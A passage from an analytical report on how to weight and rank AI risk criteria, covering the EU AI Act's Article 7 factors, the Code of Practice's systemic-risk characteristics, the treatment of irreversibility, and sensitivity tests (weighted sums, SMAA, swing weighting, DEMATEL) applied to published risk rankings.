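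| f | Potential extent of harm: intensity, number of people, effect on a particular group | Forecast and value judgment |
| g | How far people depend on the outcome and cannot opt out | Practical and legal fact |
| h | Imbalance of power, or vulnerability of those affected | Social fact and value judgment |
| i | How easily someone can correct or reverse the outcome | Technical fact, with one answer fixed by law |
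| j | Size and likelihood of the benefits | Forecast and value judgment |
| k | Whether EU law already prevents the harm or offers redress | Legal analysis |

Breadth appears in both (b) and (f), and (f) goes beyond the usual meaning. Under (f), a harm is more serious if it can affect many people or if it disproportionately affects one group, even a small one. A score based only on the number of people affected would rate harm to a small group low.

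Under a special rule on reversibility, outcomes that harm health, safety or fundamental rights never count as easily correctable or reversible. Only those harms can put a use on the list, so the answer to (i) will nearly always be the same. The rule prevents a company whose software wrongly refuses people welfare benefits from arguing that the harm is small because an official can pay them later. But it also puts a refusal that someone corrects the next day in the same category as a permanent injury.

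Point (i) therefore does little to separate one use from another. The Commission can still distinguish temporary from permanent harms, but only under "intensity" in (f). Point (k) also fixes an answer in advance, since a right to claim damages doesn't count as redress. That seems consistent with the rule on reversibility, because compensation rarely undoes a harm.

### What marks a systemic risk

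Companies that sign the safety chapter must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents, loss of control over a model, large-scale cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. To decide what else to assess, they consider the characteristics in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*:

| Characteristic | Status | Kind of judgment |
|---|---|---|
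| Specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models | Essential | Technical comparison |
| Significant impact on the EU market | Essential | Economic and legal estimate |
| Impact can spread at scale through products built on the model | Essential | Forecast of use |
| Grows with the model's capabilities | Contributing | Technical trend |
| Grows with the model's reach | Contributing | Forecast of use |
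| Can strike fast, perhaps faster than countermeasures | Contributing | Comparison of two speeds |
| Can set off other systemic risks or chain reactions | Contributing | Causal analysis |
| Difficult or impossible to reverse | Contributing | Estimate of the effort needed for repair |
| A few people or events can cause disproportionate harm | Contributing | Comparison of cause and effect |

The Code doesn't specify how many contributing characteristics a risk needs, so one company could include a risk that another leaves out.

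Breadth is partly an essential criterion for whether a harm is systemic, whereas irreversibility is only a contributing one. A harm that spreads widely can therefore be systemic even if engineers could eventually repair all of it, but a permanent harm that can't spread isn't systemic, however severe it is for the victims.

The two texts also set different thresholds for reversibility. The criterion in Article 7 is whether an outcome is "easily" reversible, while the Code's characteristic covers changes that take "extraordinary effort, resources, or time" to repair. A harm that takes a few months of ordinary work to undo would probably be neither easily reversible under Article 7 nor hard enough to repair to fall under the Code's characteristic.

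Several characteristics overlap. For example, a risk that can spread through many products will usually also grow with the model's reach. The overlap matters less than it would in a weighted sum, although an assessor might still be swayed by a risk that has six of the characteristics.

### Deciding without a total

Some of the criteria are strict requirements, which no score on another criterion can offset. Under Article 7, the Commission can't add a use that lies outside the listed areas, even if the harm would be severe, widespread and permanent.

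Uses already on the list set the threshold for adding new ones. The Commission needs no weights to apply it when a new use is at least as worrying as some listed use on every criterion. If the new use is worse on some criteria and better on others, the Commission has to trade them off. It could decide, for example, that large benefits outweigh a small chance of permanent harm. A list of criteria without weights can therefore be just as compensatory as a weighted sum, but people outside the Commission cannot see how much weight each criterion received.

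Article 7 also does not specify which listed use is the benchmark. If it is the least risky one, far more new uses will qualify than if it is a typical one.

The threshold for removing a use differs from the one for adding it. The use must no longer pose any significant risk, and its removal must not reduce the overall level of protection. A listed use could therefore fall below the risk level required to add a new use, but stay on the list because its risk is still significant. Of two equally risky uses, one can be listed and the other not, which couldn't happen if the Commission ranked all uses and applied one cut-off.

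The Code's thresholds apply to each risk separately. Companies define measurable tiers, based mainly on what a model can do, and add a safety margin for errors in their assessment. They may release a model only if every identified risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable. An unacceptable biological risk therefore blocks release even if all other risks are tiny, whereas averaging the risks might hide it.

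However, compensation can still occur within a single risk. The European Commission's chapter tells companies to estimate probability and severity, and lets them use a matrix with entries such as "unlikely" and "high". A low probability could then help make a permanent harm acceptable.

The written reasons matter more because there is no total to check. Companies must give the Commission's AI Office a detailed justification for accepting the risks, and explain how they reached the decision and under what foreseeable conditions the justification would no longer hold. The EU treaties also require the Commission to give reasons for its legal acts. Parliament or the Council, which represents national governments, can block an addition to the high-risk list within three months, or six if either extends the period.

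Reasons are harder to compare than scores. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that companies' biological risk evaluations differ in their methods, baselines and reporting formats, which makes it hard to tell whether an assessment is adequate. The AI Office has been able to demand documents and run its own evaluations since 2 August 2026. But in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, Martino Lena (2026) argues that the office is still enforcing rules using definitions that the companies partly control. Lena proposes a public taxonomy of choices, such as what counts as safe and when to stop testing, that would make those choices visible without dictating them. Publishing the weights behind a ranking similarly makes its choices visible.

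### A veto and a weighted sum

Neither text contains a veto rule, under which irreversibility alone would move a risk to the top of a list whatever its other scores. In an invented example, a public agency compares two risks from its AI tools, using weights of 0.3 for severity, 0.3 for likelihood, 0.2 for breadth and 0.2 for irreversibility.

| Risk | Severity | Likelihood | Breadth | Irreversibility | Weighted sum |
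|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leak of DNA records | 6 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 5.4 |
| Wrongly refused benefits | 6 | 9 | 5 | 3 | 6.1 |

Refused benefits rank first in the weighted sum. They score seven points higher than the leak on likelihood, which adds 2.1 to their total, and seven points lower on irreversibility, which subtracts 1.4. The leak would rank first only if irreversibility had more weight than likelihood.

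Now suppose the agency puts at the top any risk that scores at least 5 for severity and at least 9 for irreversibility. The leak comes first because people can't change their DNA, and it stays first no matter how likely refused benefits are.

The veto has its own weaknesses. If the experts had given the leak an 8 for irreversibility, it would have dropped to second place. The veto would also still put the leak first even if the agency destroyed the records and the likelihood fell to 0. Requiring a minimum likelihood would fix this, but experts are often least sure about the likelihood of rare events. A veto based on Article 7's rule would probably apply to both risks, since wrongly refusing benefits can infringe a fundamental right, so it would not help the agency rank one above the other.

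EU law uses irreversibility as a threshold for reporting incidents. According to the law firm BCLP, companies have two days to tell the AI Office that a model has led to a "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. Likelihood is not a criterion, because the event has already happened. But two days may be too short to find out whether the damage is permanent, and a two-week blackout followed by a full recovery might not qualify.

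### Whether irreversibility should count separately

The main reason to treat irreversibility separately is the one *The AI Risk Spectrum* gives for existential catastrophe, the lost chance to learn from a mistake. It applies to smaller decisions too. Suppose a government is unsure about a new use of AI. There is an even chance that it will bring a gain of €10 million a year or a loss of €20 million a year, for ten years. If officials can stop it after a bad first year, the expected result in millions of euros is

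0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 20 = +40

If they can't stop it, the result is

0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 200 = −50

The yearly loss and its likelihood are the same for both uses, but the government should try the first and reject the second. An expert who scored severity by the yearly loss would miss the difference.

The same example supports the case against making irreversibility a separate criterion. An expert who scored severity by total loss would compare €20 million with €200 million, and those figures already include the effect of being unable to stop. Adding points for irreversibility would count that effect twice. The Code's rule of interpretation fits this view, since it resolves doubts about the characteristics by reference to the probability and severity of harm.

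But even a complete severity score doesn't allow for mistakes in the other scores. If experts put the yearly chance of a correctable harm at 1% when it is really 10%, the first few incidents will expose the error, and officials can tighten the rules. If the harm is permanent and affects a whole society, tightening the rules after the first incident can't undo it.

The argument is weaker for harms that are permanent only for the victim. If diagnostic software causes a patient's death, nobody can reverse the death, but the hospital can switch off the software to protect the next patient. By contrast, a company that releases a model's weights for download can't recall the copies. The Code requires companies to withdraw or recall a model if necessary, but this works only while they control access to it. The Code's suggested precautions include holding back the weights at first.

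Delay can also cause permanent harm. A death caused by a useful diagnostic tool arriving a year late is as great a loss as a death caused by a faulty tool. Article 7 counts benefits under point (j), but its rule on irreversible outcomes covers only harm that a system produces, not harm that it would have prevented. A veto based on irreversibility has the same bias unless it also covers the consequences of doing nothing.

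Treating reversibility as a separate criterion therefore seems most justified when the decision cannot be reversed, as with a public release of model weights. For deaths and injuries, severity scores probably already reflect permanence. An analyst can check by asking the experts whether they would lower their severity scores if the harm were reversible.

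## Testing whether a ranking survives other weights

Alshehhi and colleagues published all the average scores behind their ranking of 11 AI procurement risks in the United Arab Emirates, so anyone can recompute the ranking with other weights. Their formula multiplies occurrence, severity and non-detection, which gives each the same influence. The recalculations below are original to this report.

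### Leaving scores out

The simplest test is to drop one or two of the three scores. An equals sign marks a tie.

| Risk | All three | Occurrence × severity | Severity alone | Occurrence alone | Non-detection alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy and security | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4= |
| Integration | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8= |
| Ethical | 3 | 4 | 3= | 8= | 2 |
| System malfunction | 4 | 3 | 3= | 4= | 6 |
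| Legal | 5 | 10 | 6= | 10 | 1 |
| Miscommunication | 6 | 6 | 5 | 8= | 4= |
| Lack of skills | 7 | 8 | 9 | 6 | 8= |
| Vendor | 8 | 7 | 10 | 3 | 10 |
| Financial | 9= | 5 | 8 | 4= | 11 |
| Time frame | 9= | 9 | 11 | 7 | 7 |
| Environmental | 11 | 11 | 6= | 11 | 3 |

Without non-detection, legal risk falls from fifth to tenth and financial risk rises from ninth to fifth. Ranking by severity alone moves environmental risk from last place to joint sixth. Privacy stays first in every column except the last.

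### Giving the scores unequal weights

In a product, multiplying one criterion by a constant raises every risk's score by the same proportion and can't change the order. The weights therefore have to be exponents, which gives a weighted geometric mean:

score = Oᵃ × Sᵇ × Dᶜ, where a + b + c = 1

With all three weights at 1/3, this is the cube root of the published product, so the order stays the same. Now let occurrence and severity share the remaining weight equally, so that a = b = (1 − c)/2. Occurrence times severity is 64.8 for privacy and 32.76 for legal risk, and their non-detection scores are 5.3 and 6.2. Legal risk passes privacy when

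(6.2 / 5.3)ᶜ > (64.8 / 32.76)^((1 − c)/2)

Taking logarithms gives 0.157c > 0.341(1 − c), so c must exceed 0.685. Non-detection would need more than twice the combined weight of the other two criteria, which few people would defend.

The same calculation for financial and legal risk gives 0.080(1 − c) > 0.366c, so financial risk leads when non-detection has less than 17.9% of the weight. Many reasonable people might set it that low.

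Legal risk climbs through every place from tenth to first as the weight of non-detection increases. It ranks fifth only when that weight is between 32.8% and 38.3%, and the published formula's 33.3% is just inside that range. The order in the middle of the ranking therefore depends on a weight that nobody chose deliberately, although first place is stable.

The top of the ranking remains stable under a different formula, and the middle remains sensitive to the weights. For example, the analyst can rescale each criterion so that the lowest score on the list is 0 and the highest is 1, then add the criteria instead of multiplying them. Legal risk still needs a non-detection weight of about 60% to rank above privacy.

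### What no weights can change

Privacy scores at least as high as seven of the other ten risks on all three criteria, so it dominates them. It doesn't dominate ethical, legal or environmental risk, because those are harder to detect. Privacy therefore can't fall below fourth place under any positive weights, or under any formula in which a higher score always raises the total. Financial risk can't rise above fourth, because privacy, integration and system malfunction all dominate it.

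In 16 of the 55 pairs in this list, one risk dominates the other, so their order is the same under any weights; the order of the other 39 pairs depends on the weights. Someone choosing a single option can discard dominated options, but a risk list should keep dominated risks because the second-worst risk still needs attention.

The check is only as reliable as the scores. Privacy and miscommunication both average 5.3 for non-detection, so if one of the 15 experts changed a score by one point, privacy might no longer dominate miscommunication. This would hardly matter in practice, because privacy is far ahead on the other two criteria.

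### Changing one weight at a time

The thresholds above come from one-at-a-time sensitivity analysis, in which the analyst moves one weight and keeps the others in fixed proportion. The method is easy to explain, and it shows how wrong a weight would have to be before the order changed, which is what sceptical readers are most likely to ask. If a group can't agree on a score or weight, the British guidance in *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* suggests that the organisers record why, then use sensitivity analysis to test whether the disagreement affects the result.

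The weakness of the calculation above is that it always splits the remaining weight equally between occurrence and severity. Legal risk passes privacy at 68.5% with an equal split, at 61.6% if severity gets all the remaining weight, and at 73.3% if occurrence does. That range is narrow enough not to matter. But the threshold at which financial risk passes legal risk rises from 17.9% to 32.5% if occurrence gets all the remaining weight, and disappears if severity does, because financial risk scores 6.2 for severity and legal risk scores 6.3. A single threshold of 18% therefore makes this comparison look more settled than it is.

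### Sampling all the weights

Stochastic multicriteria acceptability analysis (SMAA) varies all the weights at once. Lahdelma, Hokkanen and Salminen (1998), in *SMAA*, designed it for groups that can't or won't state their weights. The analyst works out which weights would put each option first. *SMAA-2* extended this to every rank, partly because counting only first places can favour extreme options over good compromises. A risk list needs *SMAA-2* because a risk that nearly always ranks second matters a great deal.

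The usual procedure is a simulation:

1. Draw a random set of weights that sum to 1. For three criteria, this can mean cutting a line of length 1 at two random points and using the three pieces.
2. Compute every risk's total and sort the list.
3. Repeat thousands of times and count how often each risk takes each rank.

(Drawing three random numbers and dividing by their sum looks equivalent, but it produces too many sets of nearly equal weights.)

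With only three criteria, the possible sets of weights form a triangle, so the share of them that ranks each risk first can be calculated as an area, without simulation. Legal risk beats privacy in the corner where non-detection has most of the weight. This corner covers the last 26.7% of the edge between occurrence and non-detection, where non-detection has over 73.3% of the weight, and the last 38.4% of the edge between severity and non-detection, where it has over 61.6%. The corner therefore takes up 0.267 × 0.384, or about 10%, of the triangle. No other risk ever comes first, so privacy ranks first in the remaining 90% or so.

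| Risk | Published rank | Share of weights giving that rank | Possible ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy and security | 1 | 90% | 1 to 4 |
| Integration | 2 | 58% | 2 to 8 |
| Legal | 5 | 7% | 1 to 10 |
| Environmental | 11 | 52% | 3 to 11 |

Fifth is one of the least common ranks for legal risk, which comes sixth under 23% of the weightings, tenth under 20% and first under 10%.

These percentages treat every set of weights as equally plausible, including one that gives non-detection 95% of the weight, so they are not probabilities that a rank is correct. A modest restriction on the weights can change the percentages. Financial risk ranks above legal risk under 30% of all weights, but under 66% of those in which non-detection counts no more than either of the other criteria. Privacy always ranks first under the same restriction.

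Sampling weights, like setting them equal, favours whichever concern is divided into the most criteria, because each of n criteria gets 1/n of the weight on average.

SMAA can sample uncertain scores as well as a range of weights. IMI PROTECT's *SMAA (Stochastic Multi-attribute Acceptability Analysis)*, which deals with weighing a drug's benefits against its risks, describes doing both and recommends the method for further appraisal. The UAE study gives only averages, so the shares above don't reflect any disagreement among its experts.

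### Asking people for weights

Sampling shows which weights matter, but a decision-maker may eventually have to choose them. "How important is severity?" has no usable answer unless the analyst also gives the range over which severity varies, just as the importance of safety in choosing a car depends on how much the cars differ in safety. Yet Parnell and Trainor (2009) observe that many analysts ask only about importance.

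In the UAE scores, occurrence ranges from 4 to 8, a hundredfold rise in probability. Non-detection ranges only from 4.3 to 6.2, or roughly from a 38% to a 57% chance that nobody notices the problem. A manager would probably say that noticing problems in time is very important, but that moving from 38% to 57% doesn't matter as much as a hundredfold rise in frequency.

Swing weighting uses the second kind of question. The group imagines a risk with the lowest score on every criterion, decides which criterion would matter most to raise to the top of its range, and gives that rise 100 points. It then rates the rises on the other criteria relative to that one. Suppose occurrence gets 100, severity 80 and non-detection 20. Dividing by the total of 200 gives weights of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. With the scores rescaled from 0 to 1, privacy comes first with 0.95, and financial risk leads legal risk by 0.37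 to 0.36. The points are invented, but they show how a question about ranges could reverse the published order.

Without stated ranges, removing a risk can also reverse the order of two others, as in the original form of AHP. Suppose an agency considers only severity and non-detection, weights them equally and rescales each from the lowest score on the list to the highest. System malfunction then leads integration by 0.444 to 0.432. If the agency removes privacy from the list, the top severity score falls from 8.1 to 7.1, so each point of severity covers more of the range. Integration then leads by 0.632 to 0.618, even though the agency hasn't changed the original scores or the weights.

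The Government Analysis Function calls this kind of scale "local" because the items on the list set its limits. On a "global" scale, the analyst defines the limits independently of the items. Global limits prevent the reversal, but the group still has to see them before it gives any weights.

### The case for equal weights

Some analysts would skip all this and weight every criterion equally. The best-known defence of equal weighting is in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, where Dawes (1979) compared several ways of predicting outcomes such as students' grades from a handful of measurements. The table gives the correlation between predictions and outcomes, where 1 would be perfect. The regression figures are for cases not used to fit the weights.

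| Outcome | Human judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Regression weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Illinois students' grades | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Faculty ratings of Oregon students | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Equal weights beat the judges every time, and the statistically fitted weights in two of the three cases. Even random weights beat the judges, provided each had the right sign. Dawes concluded that people are good at choosing what to measure but bad at combining the measurements. Fitted weights need perhaps 15 or 20 observations for each measurement before they outperform equal ones.

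Harford (2026), in *The surprising power of simple predictions*, gives the example of a formula that predicts whether a couple is happy by subtracting how often they argue from how often they have sex. Of 30 happy couples, 28 had sex more often than they argued. According to Dawes, all 12 unhappy couples argued more often than they had sex.

This is a good argument for not agonising over whether a weight should be 0.30 or 0.35, but a much weaker one for using equal weights in a risk ranking. Equal weighting requires measurements on comparable scales, and Dawes calls it "nonsensical" without them. The evidence also concerns predictions that researchers could check, whereas no later observation will show how much irreversibility should have counted.

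The third reason is that weights matter little only when the criteria don't pull against each other. Take two standardised criteria X and Y with correlation r. One analyst gives X twice the weight of Y, and another does the reverse. The correlation between their totals is

(4 + 5r) / (5 + 4r)

If r is 0, the correlation between the two sets of totals is 0.80, the figure Dawes gives. If r is 0.6, it is 0.95, and the choice of weights hardly matters overall, although any particular risk could still change place. In the UAE scores, occurrence and non-detection have a correlation of −0.46, which lowers the correlation between totals to 0.54. This negative correlation is unsurprising, because people tend to notice frequent problems, and it helps explain why the middle of the ranking moves so much. A list of AI risks would have the same problem if the worst harms were also the rarest.

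### Criteria that measure the same thing

One of Dawes's own examples shows another danger of equal weights. In the 1970s, the Denver police wanted a new bullet, and civil liberties groups objected to the one they chose. Hammond and Adelman had policymakers name the criteria and ballistics experts score the bullets. The criteria were stopping an attacker from firing back, the risk of serious injury, and the risk to bystanders. Because the policymakers couldn't agree on weights, Hammond and Adelman weighted the three criteria equally.

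The scores for injury and for bystanders were almost identical because both depended on how deeply a bullet penetrates. "Equal" weights on the three criteria therefore gave about two thirds of the total to penetration and one third to stopping power. The winning bullet still satisfied everyone, probably because it was better than the old one on all three criteria. Only eight bullets were undominated, and the weights determined the choice among them.

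This kind of double counting increases a weight without anyone having argued for the increase. Rezaei (2026), in *Best-Worst Method*, asks for criteria that are comprehensive but "minimally redundant". A high correlation between criteria suggests double counting but doesn't prove it, and the British guidance advises against dropping correlated criteria unless one clearly causes the other. Severity and irreversibility may rise together across most AI risks, but an analyst who dropped irreversibility could no longer distinguish severe harms that people can repair from those they can't.

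To check whether two criteria measure the same thing, ask the experts to name a risk that would score high on one and low on the other. If nobody can, the two criteria should share a single weight. If somebody can, both belong in the table, and the group should set their weights together so that the overlap doesn't count twice. Double counting resembles splitting bias, but it would occur even if everyone gave each criterion exactly the weight they intended.

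### Risks that cause one another

Risks can overlap, just as criteria can. Suppose data leaks cost a company $10 million a year, and half of that comes from manipulated prompts. A list that gives leaks $10 million and manipulated prompts $5 million has both figures right, but together the two risks cost $10 million, not $15 million. The ranking also doesn't show that preventing prompt manipulation would halve the losses from leaks.

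DEMATEL (the decision-making trial and evaluation laboratory method) is meant to measure how risks influence each other. *Navigating ethical minefields* (Jonnala, Thomas and Mishra, 2025) applies it to 14 risks of generative AI. The panel had 45 members: 15 developers, 15 professionals who use the tools at work, and 15 policymakers and regulators. Each member made 182 judgments, rating the influence of every risk on every other from "no influence" to "very high influence". The "grey" version of the method represents each of these phrases as a range of numbers, much as fuzzy methods do, and later reduces the range to a single number.

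After scaling the averages down into a matrix X, the standard method adds up direct and indirect influence:

T = X + X² + X³ + …

X² covers influence that passes through one other risk, X³ through two, and so on. The sum of a risk's row in T is the influence it gives, and the sum of its column is the influence it receives. Adding the two gives its total influence, and subtracting the influence received from the influence given shows how far it is a net cause. The sums below come from the policymakers' matrix, with ranks among all 14 risks in brackets.

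| Risk | Gives | Receives | Total influence | Net cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial prompts | 2.52 | 2.18 | 4.70 (1) | +0.34 (4) |
| Toxic output | 2.47 | 2.16 | 4.63 (2) | +0.31 (5) |
| Improper usage | 2.39 | 2.12 | 4.51 (3) | +0.27 (7) |
| Lack of model transparency | 1.98 | 2.20 | 4.18 (5) | −0.22 (11) |
| Poorly explained output | 2.40 | 1.70 | 4.10 (6) | +0.70 (2) |
| Output bias | 2.31 | 1.28 | 3.59 (7) | +1.03 (1) |
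| Software security flaws | 0.75 | 2.25 | 3.00 (9) | −1.50 (14) |
| Copyright infringement | 1.18 | 0.63 | 1.81 (14) | +0.55 (3) |

Copyright infringement ranks last of the 14 risks by total influence but third by net cause. It ranks third only because other risks barely affect it, and just two risks influence others less. An agency that wants to prevent knock-on effects should therefore use the "gives" column, where adversarial prompts rank first, rather than either combined measure. None of the columns measures harm, so a trivial risk that sets off many other trivial ones could rank first.

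Jonnala and colleagues' written findings don't always match their matrices. They name toxic output as the developers' most influential risk, but in the developers' matrix toxic output totals 4.18 and adversarial prompts total 6.35. They also list "regulatory non-compliance" among the policymakers' three most pressing risks, but the code they give for it stands elsewhere for copyright infringement, which has the policymakers' lowest total.

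A more basic problem is that the order by net cause may be reversed. *Navigating ethical minefields* defines data bias as skewed training data that leads a model to produce biased output. Yet the policymakers' matrix gives output bias an influence of 0.24 on data bias, and only 0.13 in the other direction. The other two groups' matrices also show a stronger influence from output to data. Biased output can enter later training data, and the respondents may have been thinking of that. But some of them may also have filled in the form backwards, or somebody may have swapped its rows and columns. Undoing a swap would leave total influence unchanged but reverse the order by net cause, putting software security flaws first and output bias last. Including one pair of risks whose direction nobody disputes would have shown in which direction the respondents read the form.
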